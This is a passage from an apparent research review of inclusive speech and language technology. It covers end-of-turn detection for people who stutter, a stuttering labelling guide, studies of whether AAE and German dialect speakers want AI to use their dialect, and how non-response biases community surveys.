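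Newer systems try to use meaning as well as silence to decide when someone has finished speaking, which *Voice Agents* (2026) calls semantic endpointing. This should help with a block after "set a timer for", which is incomplete. It would help less with a block after "music" in "play some music by Nina Simone", because "play some music" is already a complete command.

Recent results suggest that voice systems still have to trade quick replies against interrupting people who pause. In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish conversation, a system that relied on silence alone had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to avoid interrupting more than 10% of speakers' pauses. Using a language model to judge whether the words sounded finished shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second. The study did not concern stuttering, and blocks may well last longer than the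 pauses it measured, half of which were shorter than 0.5 seconds.

Testers have begun to count interruptions. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) scored voice agents on disfluent speech and found that GPT-Realtime interrupted users in 13.5% of turns, Grok in 25.5% and Ultravox in 47.9%. These rates aren't comparable with Apple's, because the speech and the task were different. Grok often began looking things up before the user had finished, yet it interrupted far less than Ultravox did. This suggests that an assistant could wait longer before speaking, with less added delay, if it silently prepared its answer in the meantime. A benchmark for people who stutter would have to report the interruption rate together with the delay, since a system can reach zero interruptions by never answering.

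In Wu's *The World is Designed for Fluent People*, 13 adults who stutter described video calls on which people, like machines, mistook their pauses for the end of a turn. Better software for detecting the end of a turn won't stop people from doing this, but captions that show when a speaker is still in a block might. Adedotun proposed something similar to Tang and colleagues, so that listeners would know when a stutter was still going on.

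### Writing the labelling guide together

Such captions and the tools that both groups in the 2026 survey wanted depend on labels that show where people stutter. Tang and colleagues worked with people who stutter to write a guide for making these labels. Wu, the senior researcher, is the only one of the three researchers who stutters.

In the first phase, the team compared two sets of labels for the podcast clips in SEP-28k, a widely used stuttering dataset. Trained annotators who were not clinicians made the original labels, and Sridhar corrected a sample of them for his study of Whisper. He changed the labels on about a quarter of the clips. Across five types of event, the original annotators marked 939 events that he rejected and missed 352 that he heard. Sridhar prioritized clips on which the original annotators agreed unanimously, so their agreement did not guarantee accuracy. But his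 labels are one person's judgement, and some of the differences may be his mistakes.

The team then interviewed Sridhar and Rong Gong, one of StammerTalk's leaders, about what they listened for. Sridhar said the original annotators had followed "a rigid playbook", in which any "um" was a filler and any pause a block. He paid attention to breathing, pace and strain in the voice, which helped him tell a block from a pause for thought. Gong listened for the small sounds that teeth or vocal cords make when someone is struggling to speak. He could also often tell when a speaker had replaced a word to avoid stuttering.

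In the second phase, in June and July 2025, Sridhar and Gong tested a draft guide on recordings and discussed their differences with the team. Two therapists, Jia Bin, who stutters, and Julia Kerrigan, who doesn't, then labelled 15 minutes of speech and discussed their differences with the team too, but the listeners still heard different things despite listening carefully.

| Word | One annotator | Another annotator |
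|---|---|---|
| how | A repeated word, then a stretched "h" with a block | A block that the speaker tries to push through |
| open | A light block, then two repeated sounds | One repeated sound |
| from | A repeated "o" | A stretched "o" |
| working | A stretched sound | No stutter |

Sridhar explained his reading of "how" by comparing a block to a jammed door that a person keeps bumping into, and a prolongation to a heavy door that they push open slowly. The sound alone could support either label. But experience of stuttering wasn't enough for agreement. Sridhar and Wu listened to one clip twice, and she still couldn't hear the block that he heard.

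In the third phase, the four speakers who had discussed uses for transcripts also checked the labels on their own recordings. Adedotun and Amina found short fillers that the annotators had missed. Tatianna said that one passage certainly sounded like repetition, but that she knew from experience it was how she sounded during a block. An outside listener, even one who stuttered, could not have known this.

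Several decisions in the guide trade detail against labour:

- Gong thought that recording the length of pauses could help stop assistants from cutting people off. The group left it out because software can calculate it from the time stamps and block labels.
- The number of repetitions matters for a verbatim transcript but not for detecting that someone stuttered. Counting fast ones can take many replays.
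- When annotators can't tell whether a speaker repeated a short word or only its first sound, they label it as a repeated word.
- Sridhar relied on breathing to find blocks, but Jia Bin warned that people also use breathing to avoid them. The guide mentions breathing as a clue and tells annotators not to treat such clues as rules.

Kerrigan also noticed that the labelling software showed segments that a recogniser had cut automatically, and that quiet blocks could fall in the gaps between them. The guide now includes an instruction for annotators to listen beyond the segments. Developers often trim silence from training recordings in the same way, which Tang and colleagues blame for some of the interruptions that people who stutter experience.

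The guide's notation also makes it unnecessary to choose between the two kinds of transcript when labelling. Annotators put repeated material and fillers in brackets and add a letter for the type of event, so "I, I um think we should go" becomes:

`[I]/r I [um]/i think we should go`

A program can produce the intended-speech transcript, "I think we should go", by deleting the letter codes, the brackets and everything inside them, or the verbatim transcript by deleting only the codes and brackets. Blocks and prolongations have their own codes, so a therapist could also have a version that shows these events, which ordinary spelling leaves out.

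Tang and colleagues do not report whether annotators who use the guide agree more often than the original SEP-28k annotators, whose agreement on prolongations was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. They also have not tested whether the new labels improve a recogniser. Most of the eight participants were also active in stuttering organisations, and several had technical expertise, so other people who stutter might make some of the distinctions differently. The team expects to keep revising the guide, and Kerrigan and Benji now review the labels for all speakers in the project's collection.

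## Whether speakers want machines to use their dialect

People who stutter disagree about how closely a transcript should follow their speech. Speakers of a dialect have a further choice, because a chatbot or voice assistant can reply in their dialect as well as understand it. If it understands the dialect, they can use it without changing how they talk. Developers who learn that speech recognisers work poorly for speakers of African American English (AAE) might guess that an inclusive assistant should both understand AAE and reply in it.

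Speakers have an obvious reason to want machines to understand their dialect, but it is much less obvious that they want machines to speak it. The people in Liang and Wassink's study who repeated themselves or put on a "white voice" would have to do so less often if assistants understood them the first time. Better recognition also need not change how an assistant talks. Howard University's AAE recordings, for example, can help train a recogniser without making any product speak AAE.

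### An experiment with AAE and queer slang

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this with 498 speakers of AAE and 487 speakers of queer slang, words and phrases associated with LGBTQ+ people and drag culture in the United States. The AAE speakers all identified as Black Americans. Participants had to say that they understood the variety well, used it often and might use phrases like the examples shown.

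Each participant watched two short videos designed to test attention, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick. After each video, they got ten questions about details most viewers would miss, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An agent offered help with every question, in Mainstream US English after one video and in the participant's own variety after the other. Participants saw only the opening of the agent's answer, such as "Of course, I think it's…" or "Fa sho, I feel like it's…", and chose whether to use it or answer the question themselves. The researchers measured reliance as the share of questions on which a participant chose the agent. They told participants that accepting a right answer would earn points and accepting a wrong one would lose them, but they did not actually keep score.

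The researchers predicted that people would rely more on the agent that used their variety, trust it more, feel more satisfied and less frustrated, sense more social presence (a feeling of human connection) and prefer it overall. All six predictions failed for AAE speakers, and the mainstream agent did significantly better on five of the measures. For queer slang speakers, only the prediction about social presence held.

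The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is usually called small. Positive numbers favour the mainstream agent, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12 | 0.08 (n.s.) |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
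| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Lower frustration | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Social presence | −0.05 (n.s.) | −0.23 |
| Overall preference | 0.44 | 0.01 (n.s.) |

These results cover the 399 AAE speakers and 406 queer slang speakers who said that one agent definitely used their variety and the other didn't use it at all. AAE speakers accepted help from the mainstream agent on 72% of questions and from the AAE agent on 68%. Their overall preference was much clearer, with 70% choosing the mainstream agent. Queer slang speakers split almost evenly in overall preference. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the mainstream agent, but the difference for queer slang speakers (71% against 69%) could be due to chance.

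Greater reliance on the mainstream agent is not necessarily a benefit, because neither agent showed an actual answer that could justify the extra trust. Reliance was also only loosely related to satisfaction, which accounted for about 8% of the variation in AAE speakers' reliance on the AAE agent and 14% for the mainstream one. A developer who measured only satisfaction would therefore learn little about whether people act on an assistant's advice.

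Participants also explained their preferences in writing. One AAE speaker liked the AAE agent because its answers "felt more like me talking". Others thought it sounded like a joke, and one disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Another wrote that the mainstream agent "sounds like an intelligent being" and that the AAE agent seemed not to know proper English.

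That last comment repeats a common prejudice against AAE, so some of the preference for mainstream English may come from stigma. Some may also come from habit, because people are used to machines that speak mainstream English. A developer could argue that assistants should use AAE to weaken the stigma, but AAE speakers would then have to use an assistant that most of those in this experiment liked less, and the stigma might remain.

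### Problems with the scripts

Basoah and colleagues suggest that the two groups differed because people usually learn AAE at home as children and pick up queer slang later. The wording of the agents' scripts is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. The queer slang scripts changed only the greeting, so "Hi there, I'm somewhat confident it's" became "Hi diva, I'm somewhat confident it's". The AAE scripts also changed the rest of the phrase, and some versions sounded less certain. For example, "I'm fairly certain it's" became "kinda certain it's". Someone deciding whether to risk points on an answer has a reason to prefer "fairly certain", whatever they think of the dialect.

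Some of the AAE may also have been poor. GPT-4 translated the phrases from mainstream English, and online raters then picked the dialect that best matched each phrase. The researchers kept phrases that at least four out of five raters identified as AAE. They deliberately opened this check to people of all backgrounds, so it selected phrases that the general public associates with AAE, even if AAE speakers might never use them. For example, the answer about the watch began with "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be". In AAE, "be" in this position usually marks something habitual, so it looks out of place in a remark about what one woman wore in one video.

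### A study more favourable to AAE

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans how they would want a language model to write in everyday uses, including as a professional assistant, a personal assistant, a customer-service chatbot, a teaching avatar, and software that completes a user's own emails or text messages. Respondents could choose mainstream English always, African American English (AAE) always, automatic matching to the user's language, or a switch that the user controls. They could also say that they had no preference as long as the system worked.

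Most answers favoured either mainstream English or a switch that lets users turn on African American English (AAE). Respondents leaned towards mainstream English in formal settings, including email, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. The researchers conclude that Black Americans want at least the option of AAE. That is fair, but choosing the switch is weaker evidence of demand than it may seem, because someone who would never turn AAE on can still think others should be able to.

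Respondents found automatic matching more acceptable for text messages than for most other uses. Matching saves people from having to change a setting, but someone who writes in AAE may not want a reply in it. A model that understands a dialect may still treat its speakers unfairly. Sandoval and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models applied negative stereotypes about AAE speakers when judging their employability and criminality. Testers should therefore check that a question in AAE gets as good an answer as the same question in mainstream English, and score the style of the reply separately.

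In the second part of the study, 228 Black Americans read passages that began with real words from an interview, a tweet or a radio programme. The rest of each passage was either the original text or a continuation by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. The annotators didn't know which kind they were reading. They rated statements about the continuation from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for interviews with AAE speakers.

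| Continuation by | Contains AAE features | Sounds like a Black American | Sounds like mockery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speaker | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 1.01 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.46 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.74 |

On average, annotators did not find the generated interview passages mocking or offensive. The exception in the study was Llama's continuations of tweets, which they rated as slightly mocking, at 0.14, compared with −0.79 for the original tweets. All three models got higher mockery scores than the human writers for both interviews and tweets. Only the difference for Llama's tweets was statistically significant, but the consistent direction suggests that the models came across as slightly more mocking than the human writers.

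The high scores for AAE features suggest that the models convinced annotators they were writing AAE, but the models also seem to have used more of these features than real speakers do. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers could find this excessive. The averages also hide bad cases, such as a Mixtral passage full of spellings like "dat" and "mah" that one annotator gave the strongest possible rating for mockery. A product with millions of users would produce many such passages even if they were rare.

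### Why the two studies differ

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Participants in the experiment by Basoah and colleagues answered factual questions for points, which is a task-focused activity, and Sandoval's respondents also leaned towards mainstream English for task-focused uses. The experiment also made participants pick one of two agents, and they couldn't ask for a switch. About 30% of the AAE speakers preferred the AAE agent, so an assistant with mainstream English as its default and AAE as an option could have served both groups.

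Sandoval and colleagues also gave their models better material, with two to five samples of real AAE from interviews or tweets in each prompt. Without samples, the models often ignored the instructions or refused to answer. The models could write a whole paragraph, whereas participants in the other experiment judged an agent by half-sentences such as "I'm wit it, think it's".

The measures differed as well. Sandoval's annotators mostly judged whether a passage sounded like something a person would say in an interview or a tweet. Only one of the six statements was about how they would feel if a chatbot had written it. A passage can be convincing AAE and still be unwelcome from a machine, as the participant who objected to an AI using AAE made clear.

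Better-written dialect may not be enough to change speakers' preferences. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, had 12 AAE-speaking university students rate chatbot conversations in mainstream English and in light, medium and heavy AAE. The conversations covered customer service, shopping, health care, education and companionship. The students judged the light and medium versions to be grammatical and faithful to the original meaning. They still rated the mainstream version highest on every characteristic, and its lead was largest for trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role.

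Heavy AAE did worst. It had more than three changes per turn that imitated pronunciation, such as "han'" for "hand", and Finch and colleagues think these made it seem exaggerated. Some students also said the models tended to write like a young man, although the prompts described a middle-aged woman. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may write more convincing AAE, but the study gives some reason to doubt that people would then want it from a chatbot acting as their doctor.

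### A Black voice with mainstream wording

Speech can carry a dialect's sound without its grammar. In a second test by Finch and colleagues, eight AAE-speaking students watched videos of the conversations with synthetic speech. The best-rated chatbot had an African American voice and mainstream wording. It scored modestly higher than a chatbot with a mainstream voice on qualities such as ease of communication, similarity to the listener and suitability for its role. With a little AAE in its wording, the African American voice still scored higher than the mainstream voice on warmth and similarity, but heavy AAE again scored poorly.

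In *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues at IBM describe building a text-to-speech (TTS) voice. They began with three focus groups of African American employees at a large technology company, 17 people in all. The groups discussed their hopes and fears for the project, rated recordings of 11 voice actors and agreed on a woman as the best choice. They wanted clear articulation and expressiveness, but they feared stereotypes and didn't want the voice to speak "Ebonics" (another name for African American English), which they associated with caricature. One participant said, "So give us representation, but don't give us too much representation."

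The researchers recorded about six hours of the actor's speech and kept the wording in standard English. They then played ten synthetic sentences to online workers across the United States and asked what race the speaker sounded like. Listeners chose White in 62% of 713 ratings and Black or African American in 27%. They chose White 85% of the time for a comparison voice based on a White woman. In a separate test, listeners matched the African American voice to a picture of a White woman in 58% of ratings and to one of a Black woman in 36%.

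Ten African American employees then listened to the voice, and all of them recognised it as Black. On average, they guessed that 79% of Americans would too. When the researchers showed them the real results, the employees blamed stereotypes, saying that people who expect Black speakers to use slang and bad grammar would not recognise a professional Black woman. Pinhanez and colleagues think this is the likely cause but say it needs more study.

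They are right to be cautious, because the ten employees came from the earlier focus groups and already knew what the project was trying to make, while the online workers did not. Recognition also varied by sentence. Only 11% of listeners heard one sentence as Black, but 84% heard another that way. Both sentences used standard wording, so a general prejudice about grammar doesn't explain the range. The developers had also trained the software on 60 hours of speech by people who were not African American, and one of the ten employees felt that the result "took a little bit of her Black away". Testing Black and non-Black listeners in the same way, without telling either group about the project, would show how much of the difference comes from the listeners.

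The results also show why it matters who judges whether a voice is authentic. If the researchers had wanted the general public to recognise the voice, they might have had to exaggerate it, which their focus groups had warned against. One of the ten employees thought it was enough for Black listeners to recognise it. By contrast, Basoah and colleagues let people of all backgrounds decide which phrases counted as AAE, and may have ended up with the kind of exaggeration that IBM's focus groups feared.

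Both voice studies relied on well-educated people, university students in one and technology workers in the other. Black Americans who have less formal education, or who rarely use mainstream English, might give different answers about wording. But both studies found that a speaker can welcome a voice that sounds like their community without wanting a machine to imitate the community's grammar.

### What German dialect speakers asked for

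The most direct comparison of speakers' views on machines understanding their dialect and machines producing it comes from German. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and closely related regional languages in September and October 2023. Most lived in or came from areas of Germany, Switzerland and Austria where people speak these varieties. Respondents read a short description of each technology and said whether it should exist for their dialect.

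| Technology | In favour |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71% |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48% |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52% |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% |
| Transcription of dialect speech into Standard German | 61% |
| Transcription of dialect speech into written dialect | 58% |

Respondents were clearly more interested in having assistants and chatbots understand their dialect than answer in it. Some worried that a machine would not get their particular dialect right. Speech was also more popular than text, perhaps because just over half considered their dialect a spoken form unsuited to writing.

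Transcription into dialect was far more popular than a chatbot that writes in dialect, although both produce dialect text. One likely reason is that a transcript records what the person said, while a chatbot generates new text in the dialect. Support for transcription into dialect was nearly as high as for Standard German, and since the two figures add up to 119%, at least 19% of respondents wanted both. Speakers' preferences about an assistant's replies don't settle how a speech recogniser should transcribe their speech. The same is true of AAE, where a speaker may want a transcript that keeps the dialect's grammar.

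Two-thirds of survey respondents wrote in their dialect at least occasionally, most often in text messages. 65% opposed a standard spelling for their dialect, and 59% opposed a spellchecker, while 25% wanted a spellchecker. Several said that their spelling should reflect how people speak where they live, and that a spellchecker would replace it with an arbitrary standard.

Without a standard spelling, dialect transcripts are hard to score, as the Hindi recordings in the Vaani benchmark were because of spelling variation. A Bavarian speaker might write "not" as "ned" or "net", and a benchmark that accepted only one would enforce the kind of standard that most respondents rejected. In everyday use, people could give the recogniser some of their own messages so that it could learn how they write.

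Blaschke and colleagues recruited volunteers for the survey through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, so its percentages don't represent all dialect speakers. They also asked whether tools should exist, not whether respondents would use them. Only 14% knew of any language technology for their dialect, so most were judging products they had never tried. Chatbots have become much more capable and common since 2023, so some respondents might answer differently now.

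### Swiss and Low German speakers

The overall figures combine groups with very different needs. In Switzerland, dialects have high prestige, and people speak them in everyday conversation and often reserve Standard German for writing. Low German, spoken in northern Germany and the eastern Netherlands, is officially recognised as a language but is losing speakers. The table compares these groups' average ratings, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), with those of the other German and Austrian respondents.

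| Proposal | Low German (58 people) | Swiss (46) | Other German and Austrian (191) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spelling | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Spellchecker | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Assistant that understands dialect | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Assistant that answers in dialect | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
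| Dialect speech into Standard German text | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Dialect speech into dialect text | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Swiss respondents were especially keen on assistants that understand their dialect (87% were in favour) and on software that turns their speech into written Standard German. Such software would let them speak dialect and write the standard language, as they already do. They were much less interested in a chatbot that writes dialect.

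Low German speakers hardly distinguished between tools that understand Low German and tools that produce it. They rated chatbots that understand it and chatbots that answer in it equally, and they preferred transcripts in Low German to transcripts in Standard German. They also tended to favour a standard spelling for it and spellcheckers, which most other respondents rejected. A single product for all "German dialects" based on the overall results would leave out several things that Low German speakers wanted.

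Low German speakers' wish to keep their language alive may explain much of this. They were the most likely to think that more technology would make their language attractive to young people, at 4.3 on the same scale, compared with 2.7 among the Swiss. About 70% of the Low German respondents were active in preserving the language, compared with about 20% of the Swiss, so Low German speakers who care less about preservation may want less from technology.

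### Creoles, regional languages and newer surveys

Creoles are languages that developed out of contact between speakers of different languages, often under colonial rule. Blaschke and colleagues summarise a 2022 survey by Lent and colleagues of 37 speakers of several creoles. Speech recognition and synthetic speech were the most popular technologies, and spellcheckers divided opinion, much as they did among German dialect speakers. Respondents who were highly proficient in the local prestige language were less interested in technology for their creole. The survey can show that communities differ, but it included too few speakers of each creole to give much idea of what any one community wants.

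Larger surveys of regional languages found more support for tools that work with writing. According to the same summary, more speakers of Karelian, Breton, Basque and Sardinian wanted spellcheckers and translation software than didn't. Millour found similar results among 1,224 speakers of Alsatian. The contrast with the Swiss respondents is striking because most Alsatian dialects belong to the same branch of German as Swiss German. The status of a dialect may therefore matter more than its linguistic features. Swiss German is secure in daily life, while Alsatian has lost much ground to French, and its speakers may see a spellchecker as support rather than interference.

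Preferences can also vary within a language. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), a nationwide survey, compared dialects of five Indonesian languages. Among Buginese speakers, those who used the Bone dialect were more interested in information retrieval and less interested in machine translation than the others, while speakers of the Makassar dialect considered language technology less important overall. Each dialect had few respondents, and the researchers could not explain the differences. They recommend talking directly with speakers to understand them.

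*Saar-Voice* (2026), which presents a collection of recordings in the German dialect of Saarbrücken, reports that eight of nine speakers surveyed agreed that language technology could help preserve dialects, while the ninth was neutral. That is a much weaker claim than saying they want an assistant to speak the dialect, and nine people are too few to show how opinion divides.

*Versteasch du mi?* (2026) considers the German dialects of South Tyrol, in northern Italy, where researchers have not yet systematically studied technology that produces dialect. It predicts that speakers will use Standard German with such tools, because they generally consider themselves proficient in it and associate technology with standard languages. It also mentions people with more specialised needs, such as a researcher who wants dialect recordings transcribed as dialect, and suggests including learners and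 non-speakers in future surveys.

The prediction may well be right about what people will do with the tools they have, but it is a weaker guide to what they would choose if a tool understood both varieties equally well. Most speakers of German dialects also speak Standard German, yet 71% of those in the 2023 survey wanted an assistant that understood their dialect. A trial could settle the question for South Tyrol by giving people such an assistant for a few weeks and recording which variety they speak to it and which they choose for its replies.

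## People the process does not reach

Unreached users are people whom a system affects but whose views a consultation did not collect, either directly or through a random sample that represents them. Every consultation misses some of them, often for reasons that affect what they would have answered. For example, a trial of a dialect assistant in South Tyrol would show what its participants want, but speakers who never heard of the trial, or who gave up on voice assistants years ago, might want something else.

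### How people go missing

People are often left out because nobody invites them. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* surveyed 40 people who stutter, recruited through therapists' professional networks and local communities, so people who had never had therapy were less likely to take part. Most respondents were aged 18 to 44 and rated their stutter 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, so their answers provide little evidence of what older people or people with severe stutters want. Mei and colleagues recruited all the participants in their aphasia survey from one group in Boston.

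Surveys also exclude people who can't easily read the language they're written in. The stuttering questionnaire was available only in English and Spanish. Blaschke and colleagues wrote their dialect survey in German, which suits most speakers of German dialects, but an Alsatian speaker who went to school in French might have struggled with it.

The format of a survey can also be a barrier. The people with aphasia had to answer open-ended questions online, although the disorder often makes typing hard. Mei and colleagues found an average word error rate of about 31% for speakers with global aphasia, the most severe type, and 12% for those with the mildest. The people recognisers serve worst are therefore among the least likely to complete such a survey.

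Other people lack the time. The stuttering questionnaire had 35 questions and was unpaid. The dialect survey was also unpaid and took 10 to 15 minutes. Of the 441 people it reached, 16 spoke no dialect and 327 finished, so the other 98 must have dropped out, nearly a quarter of those who remained after the first question.

Distrust also keeps some people from taking part. People who stutter told Li, Liu and colleagues that they were more willing to share recordings with universities and charities than with companies. A company that consults people who stutter may therefore not hear from its strongest critics.

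The hardest people for a company to notice are those who don't use its product because it fails them. About 42% of the surveyed people who stutter used no voice-based AI tools, and many avoided them because assistants stopped listening when they stuttered. The researchers reached these people by recruiting through therapists. A company that surveyed its own voice assistant's users would hear only from people who found it good enough to keep using.

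Samiksha, the Indian project to test health chatbots, had a similar gap. Hamna and colleagues report that the 15 people who wrote its questions were aged 19 to 36, that all but one had studied beyond high school, and that all used chatbots regularly. This made them good judges of what current users want. But one of the project's themes was care of older people, and no older people wrote questions for it. One writer asked how to manage meals at home when elderly relatives needed separate arrangements, and the relatives might have asked something quite different.

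### How far off the result can be

The damage depends on how many people are missing and how much they differ from the rest. Let r be the share of people reached, p the share of them who want clean text, and q the share of unreached people who want it. The true share is

r × p + (1 − r) × q

The survey result is p, so its bias, the result minus the true share, is

(1 − r) × (p − q)

The bias equals the share of people not reached times the difference in average opinion between them and the people reached. Researchers who miss most people can still get the right answer if those people have the same average opinion as the people they reached.

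Normally nobody knows what share of the people not reached want a given output, but it must lie between 0 and 100%, which limits the possible share for the whole group. Suppose researchers reach 30% of people who stutter, and 80% of those reached want clean text. They make up 24% of the whole group. If none of the people not reached want clean text, the true share is 24%, and if all of them do, it is 24% plus 70%, or 94%.

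| Unreached people who want clean text | True share | Error in the survey's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 56 points too high |
| 20% | 38% | 42 points too high |
| 60% | 66% | 14 points too high |
| 80% | 80% | None |
| 100% | 94% | 14 points too low |

The range is always as wide as the unreached share, which is 70 points here. Surveying thousands more members of the same support groups would make the 80% estimate more precise but barely change the range.

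A range of 24% to 94% is too wide to act on, but a developer choosing a default mainly needs to know whether most people want clean text. In this example, clean text lacks a majority only if fewer than about 37% of the people not reached want it, because reaching 50% takes 26 of the remaining 70 percentage points. People who know the community can then discuss whether support could plausibly drop from 80% among those reached to below 37% among the rest. To prove a majority without that judgement, the researchers would have to reach at least 62.5% of the group.

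Knowing why people are missing can further narrow the range of possible results. Suppose 80% of a voice assistant's users who stutter say it understands them well, and 42% of people who stutter don't use such tools. Then between 46% and 88% of all people who stutter would find that the assistant understands them well. If many non-users left because the assistant kept cutting them off, the true figure is probably in the lower part of that range.

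### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters commonly reweight a lopsided sample by counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. Suppose half of a community is under 45, but 80 of 100 respondents are. Of the younger respondents, 90% want clean text, and of the older ones, 40% do. In the raw sample, 80% want clean text. If each age group counts for half, to match its share of the community, the result falls to 65%.

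This correction makes the result less precise. Each older respondent now counts four times as much as each younger one, so a few unusual answers from older respondents can shift the total. By the usual approximation, the 100 weighted answers are only about as precise as 64 answers from a sample that had the right mix to begin with.

Reweighting by age also assumes that the older people who answered resemble the older people who didn't. Suppose half of the older people are offline and only 10% of those want clean text. Then 25% of all older people want it, and the true share for the community is 57.5%. The weighted survey still gives 65%, because none of its older respondents were offline.

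Weighting responses cannot represent a group with no respondents. Samiksha's participants were 19 to 36 years old, so weighting their questions cannot show what a 75-year-old would ask. Weighting also requires knowing the make-up of both the sample and the community. To keep their survey short and anonymous, Blaschke and colleagues did not ask about education, income or gender, so nobody can reweight their results by those traits.

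Online research companies try to avoid the problem by setting quotas in advance. Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, offers US samples with quotas for age, sex, race and political affiliation. In late 2024, researchers gave the same survey of attitudes to AI to 1,510 of its participants and to 1,099 people recruited by the polling company Ipsos. They reported their findings in *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*. People who sign up for online studies can evidently think differently about AI from others of the same age, sex, race and politics.

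### Leaving out the activists

Blaschke and colleagues checked their dialect survey for a likely distortion, since people who work to preserve a dialect may be unusually keen on technology for it. Of the 327 respondents, 115 said they did such work, so the researchers recalculated the average ratings, on a scale from 1 (useless) to 5 (useful), for the other 212.

| Technology | Everyone | Without activists |
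|---|---|---|
| Assistant that understands dialect | 3.75 | 3.80 |
| Dialect speech into Standard German text | 3.46 | 3.48 |
| Dialect speech into dialect text | 3.38 | 3.24 |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| Assistant that answers in dialect | 3.14 | 3.01 |
| Software that reads dialect text aloud | 3.13 | 2.99 |
| Search engine for dialect queries | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 2.76 | 2.59 |
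| Spellchecker | 2.38 | 2.08 |

Leaving out the activists' answers hardly changed the order of the 13 technologies in the survey, with only two pairs of neighbours swapping places. But 11 of the 13 ratings fell, and the rating for spellcheckers fell most. A developer would still make the same choice about what to build first, but might decide differently about whether to build software that reads dialect aloud, because support for it dropped from slightly positive to neutral.

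The survey's main finding, that speakers care more about a machine understanding their dialect than about hearing it speak the dialect, was stronger when activists were excluded. Assistants that understand dialect scored 0.61 points higher than those that answer in it among all respondents, and 0.79 points higher without the activists.

Researchers can also reweight the activists' ratings instead of dropping them. Activists made up 35% of respondents and rated spellcheckers at 2.9 on average. If they are only 5% of dialect speakers, the average for all speakers would be about 2.1, compared with the survey's 2.4.

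Comparing activists with the other 212 respondents addresses only one kind of selection. Both groups had found an online survey about dialects and technology, read it in German and finished it for no reward, so neither includes, for example, an elderly farmer without internet access. The label "activist" was also broad. Some respondents counted themselves as active because they spoke dialect with their children, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate campaigners from ordinary speakers.

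Researchers could make similar comparisons for other kinds of selection, such as between people who answered at once and people who needed two reminders, or between regular users of voice assistants and people who rarely use them. If opinions shift steadily from the keenest respondents to the most reluctant, the opinions of people who never answered probably differ even more from those of the keenest.

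### Going out to find people

Field recruitment means approaching people in person instead of through an online link. An interviewer could visit a market or a doctor's waiting room, play two versions of a transcript aloud, ask which is better and write down the answer. This would reach people who are offline or who find questionnaires hard. It is slow, though, and people may give politer answers to a friendly interviewer than on an anonymous form.

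A little field recruitment can help a lot if researchers aim it at the people they missed. In the earlier example, they reached 30% of people who stutter and didn't know what the other 70% wanted. Suppose they now interview 50 of those others, chosen at random, and 20 want clean text. The estimate for the whole group becomes 24% from the people already reached plus 40% of the remaining 70%, or 52%. The usual margin of error for 50 interviews puts the true share between about 42% and 62%. The interviews have cut the range from 70 points to about 19. Another 5,000 answers from the support groups would hardly have narrowed it.

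Choosing those 50 at random is difficult because it requires a list of the people missed, or at least a good idea of where they are. For rare conditions, drawing names from the whole population is impractical. About 1% of people stutter, so researchers would have to contact some 10,000 people to find 100 who do, even if everybody replied. At the 0.06% prevalence that Mei and colleagues give for aphasia, finding 100 people would take about 167,000 contacts. A random draw from hospitals' stroke records would be far more practical, though it would miss people whose aphasia has another cause. Dialect speakers are common enough in many regions for an ordinary random sample to work.

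People can also decline a random invitation. If only 30% accept and the result among them is 80%, the figure for everyone invited could still be anywhere from 24% to 94%. Random selection is an improvement because it prevents researchers from inviting only the people they know, but somebody still has to persuade reluctant invitees to take part.

Payment helps people who would like to take part but can't give up the time unpaid. Samiksha paid its data workers 20 rupees for each evaluation of a reply. Payment helps less when people distrust the organiser, and it doesn't help people the recruiter never approaches. Samiksha's question writers were paid, but all of them were regular chatbot users.

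Some people need practical support more than money. Mei and colleagues had trained in supported conversation for their survey. They could build on this by letting people with severe aphasia listen to sample transcripts with a trained partner and point to the one they want. Choosing a transcript style suits this approach because it requires no writing and hardly any speech.

### Charities and clinicians as spokespersons

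When researchers can't reach people, they often ask somebody who works with those people. The organisations consulted for Samiksha reported, for example, that women may find it easier to ask a chatbot a sensitive question than to ask a relative, so the researchers kept reproductive health among the topics. A survey of chatbot users might not have revealed why the topic mattered to women who had never tried one.

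The organisations' representatives told Hamna and colleagues that their observations could not replace users' own input. Staff mostly meet people who have come to the organisation for help, and they see them in that situation.

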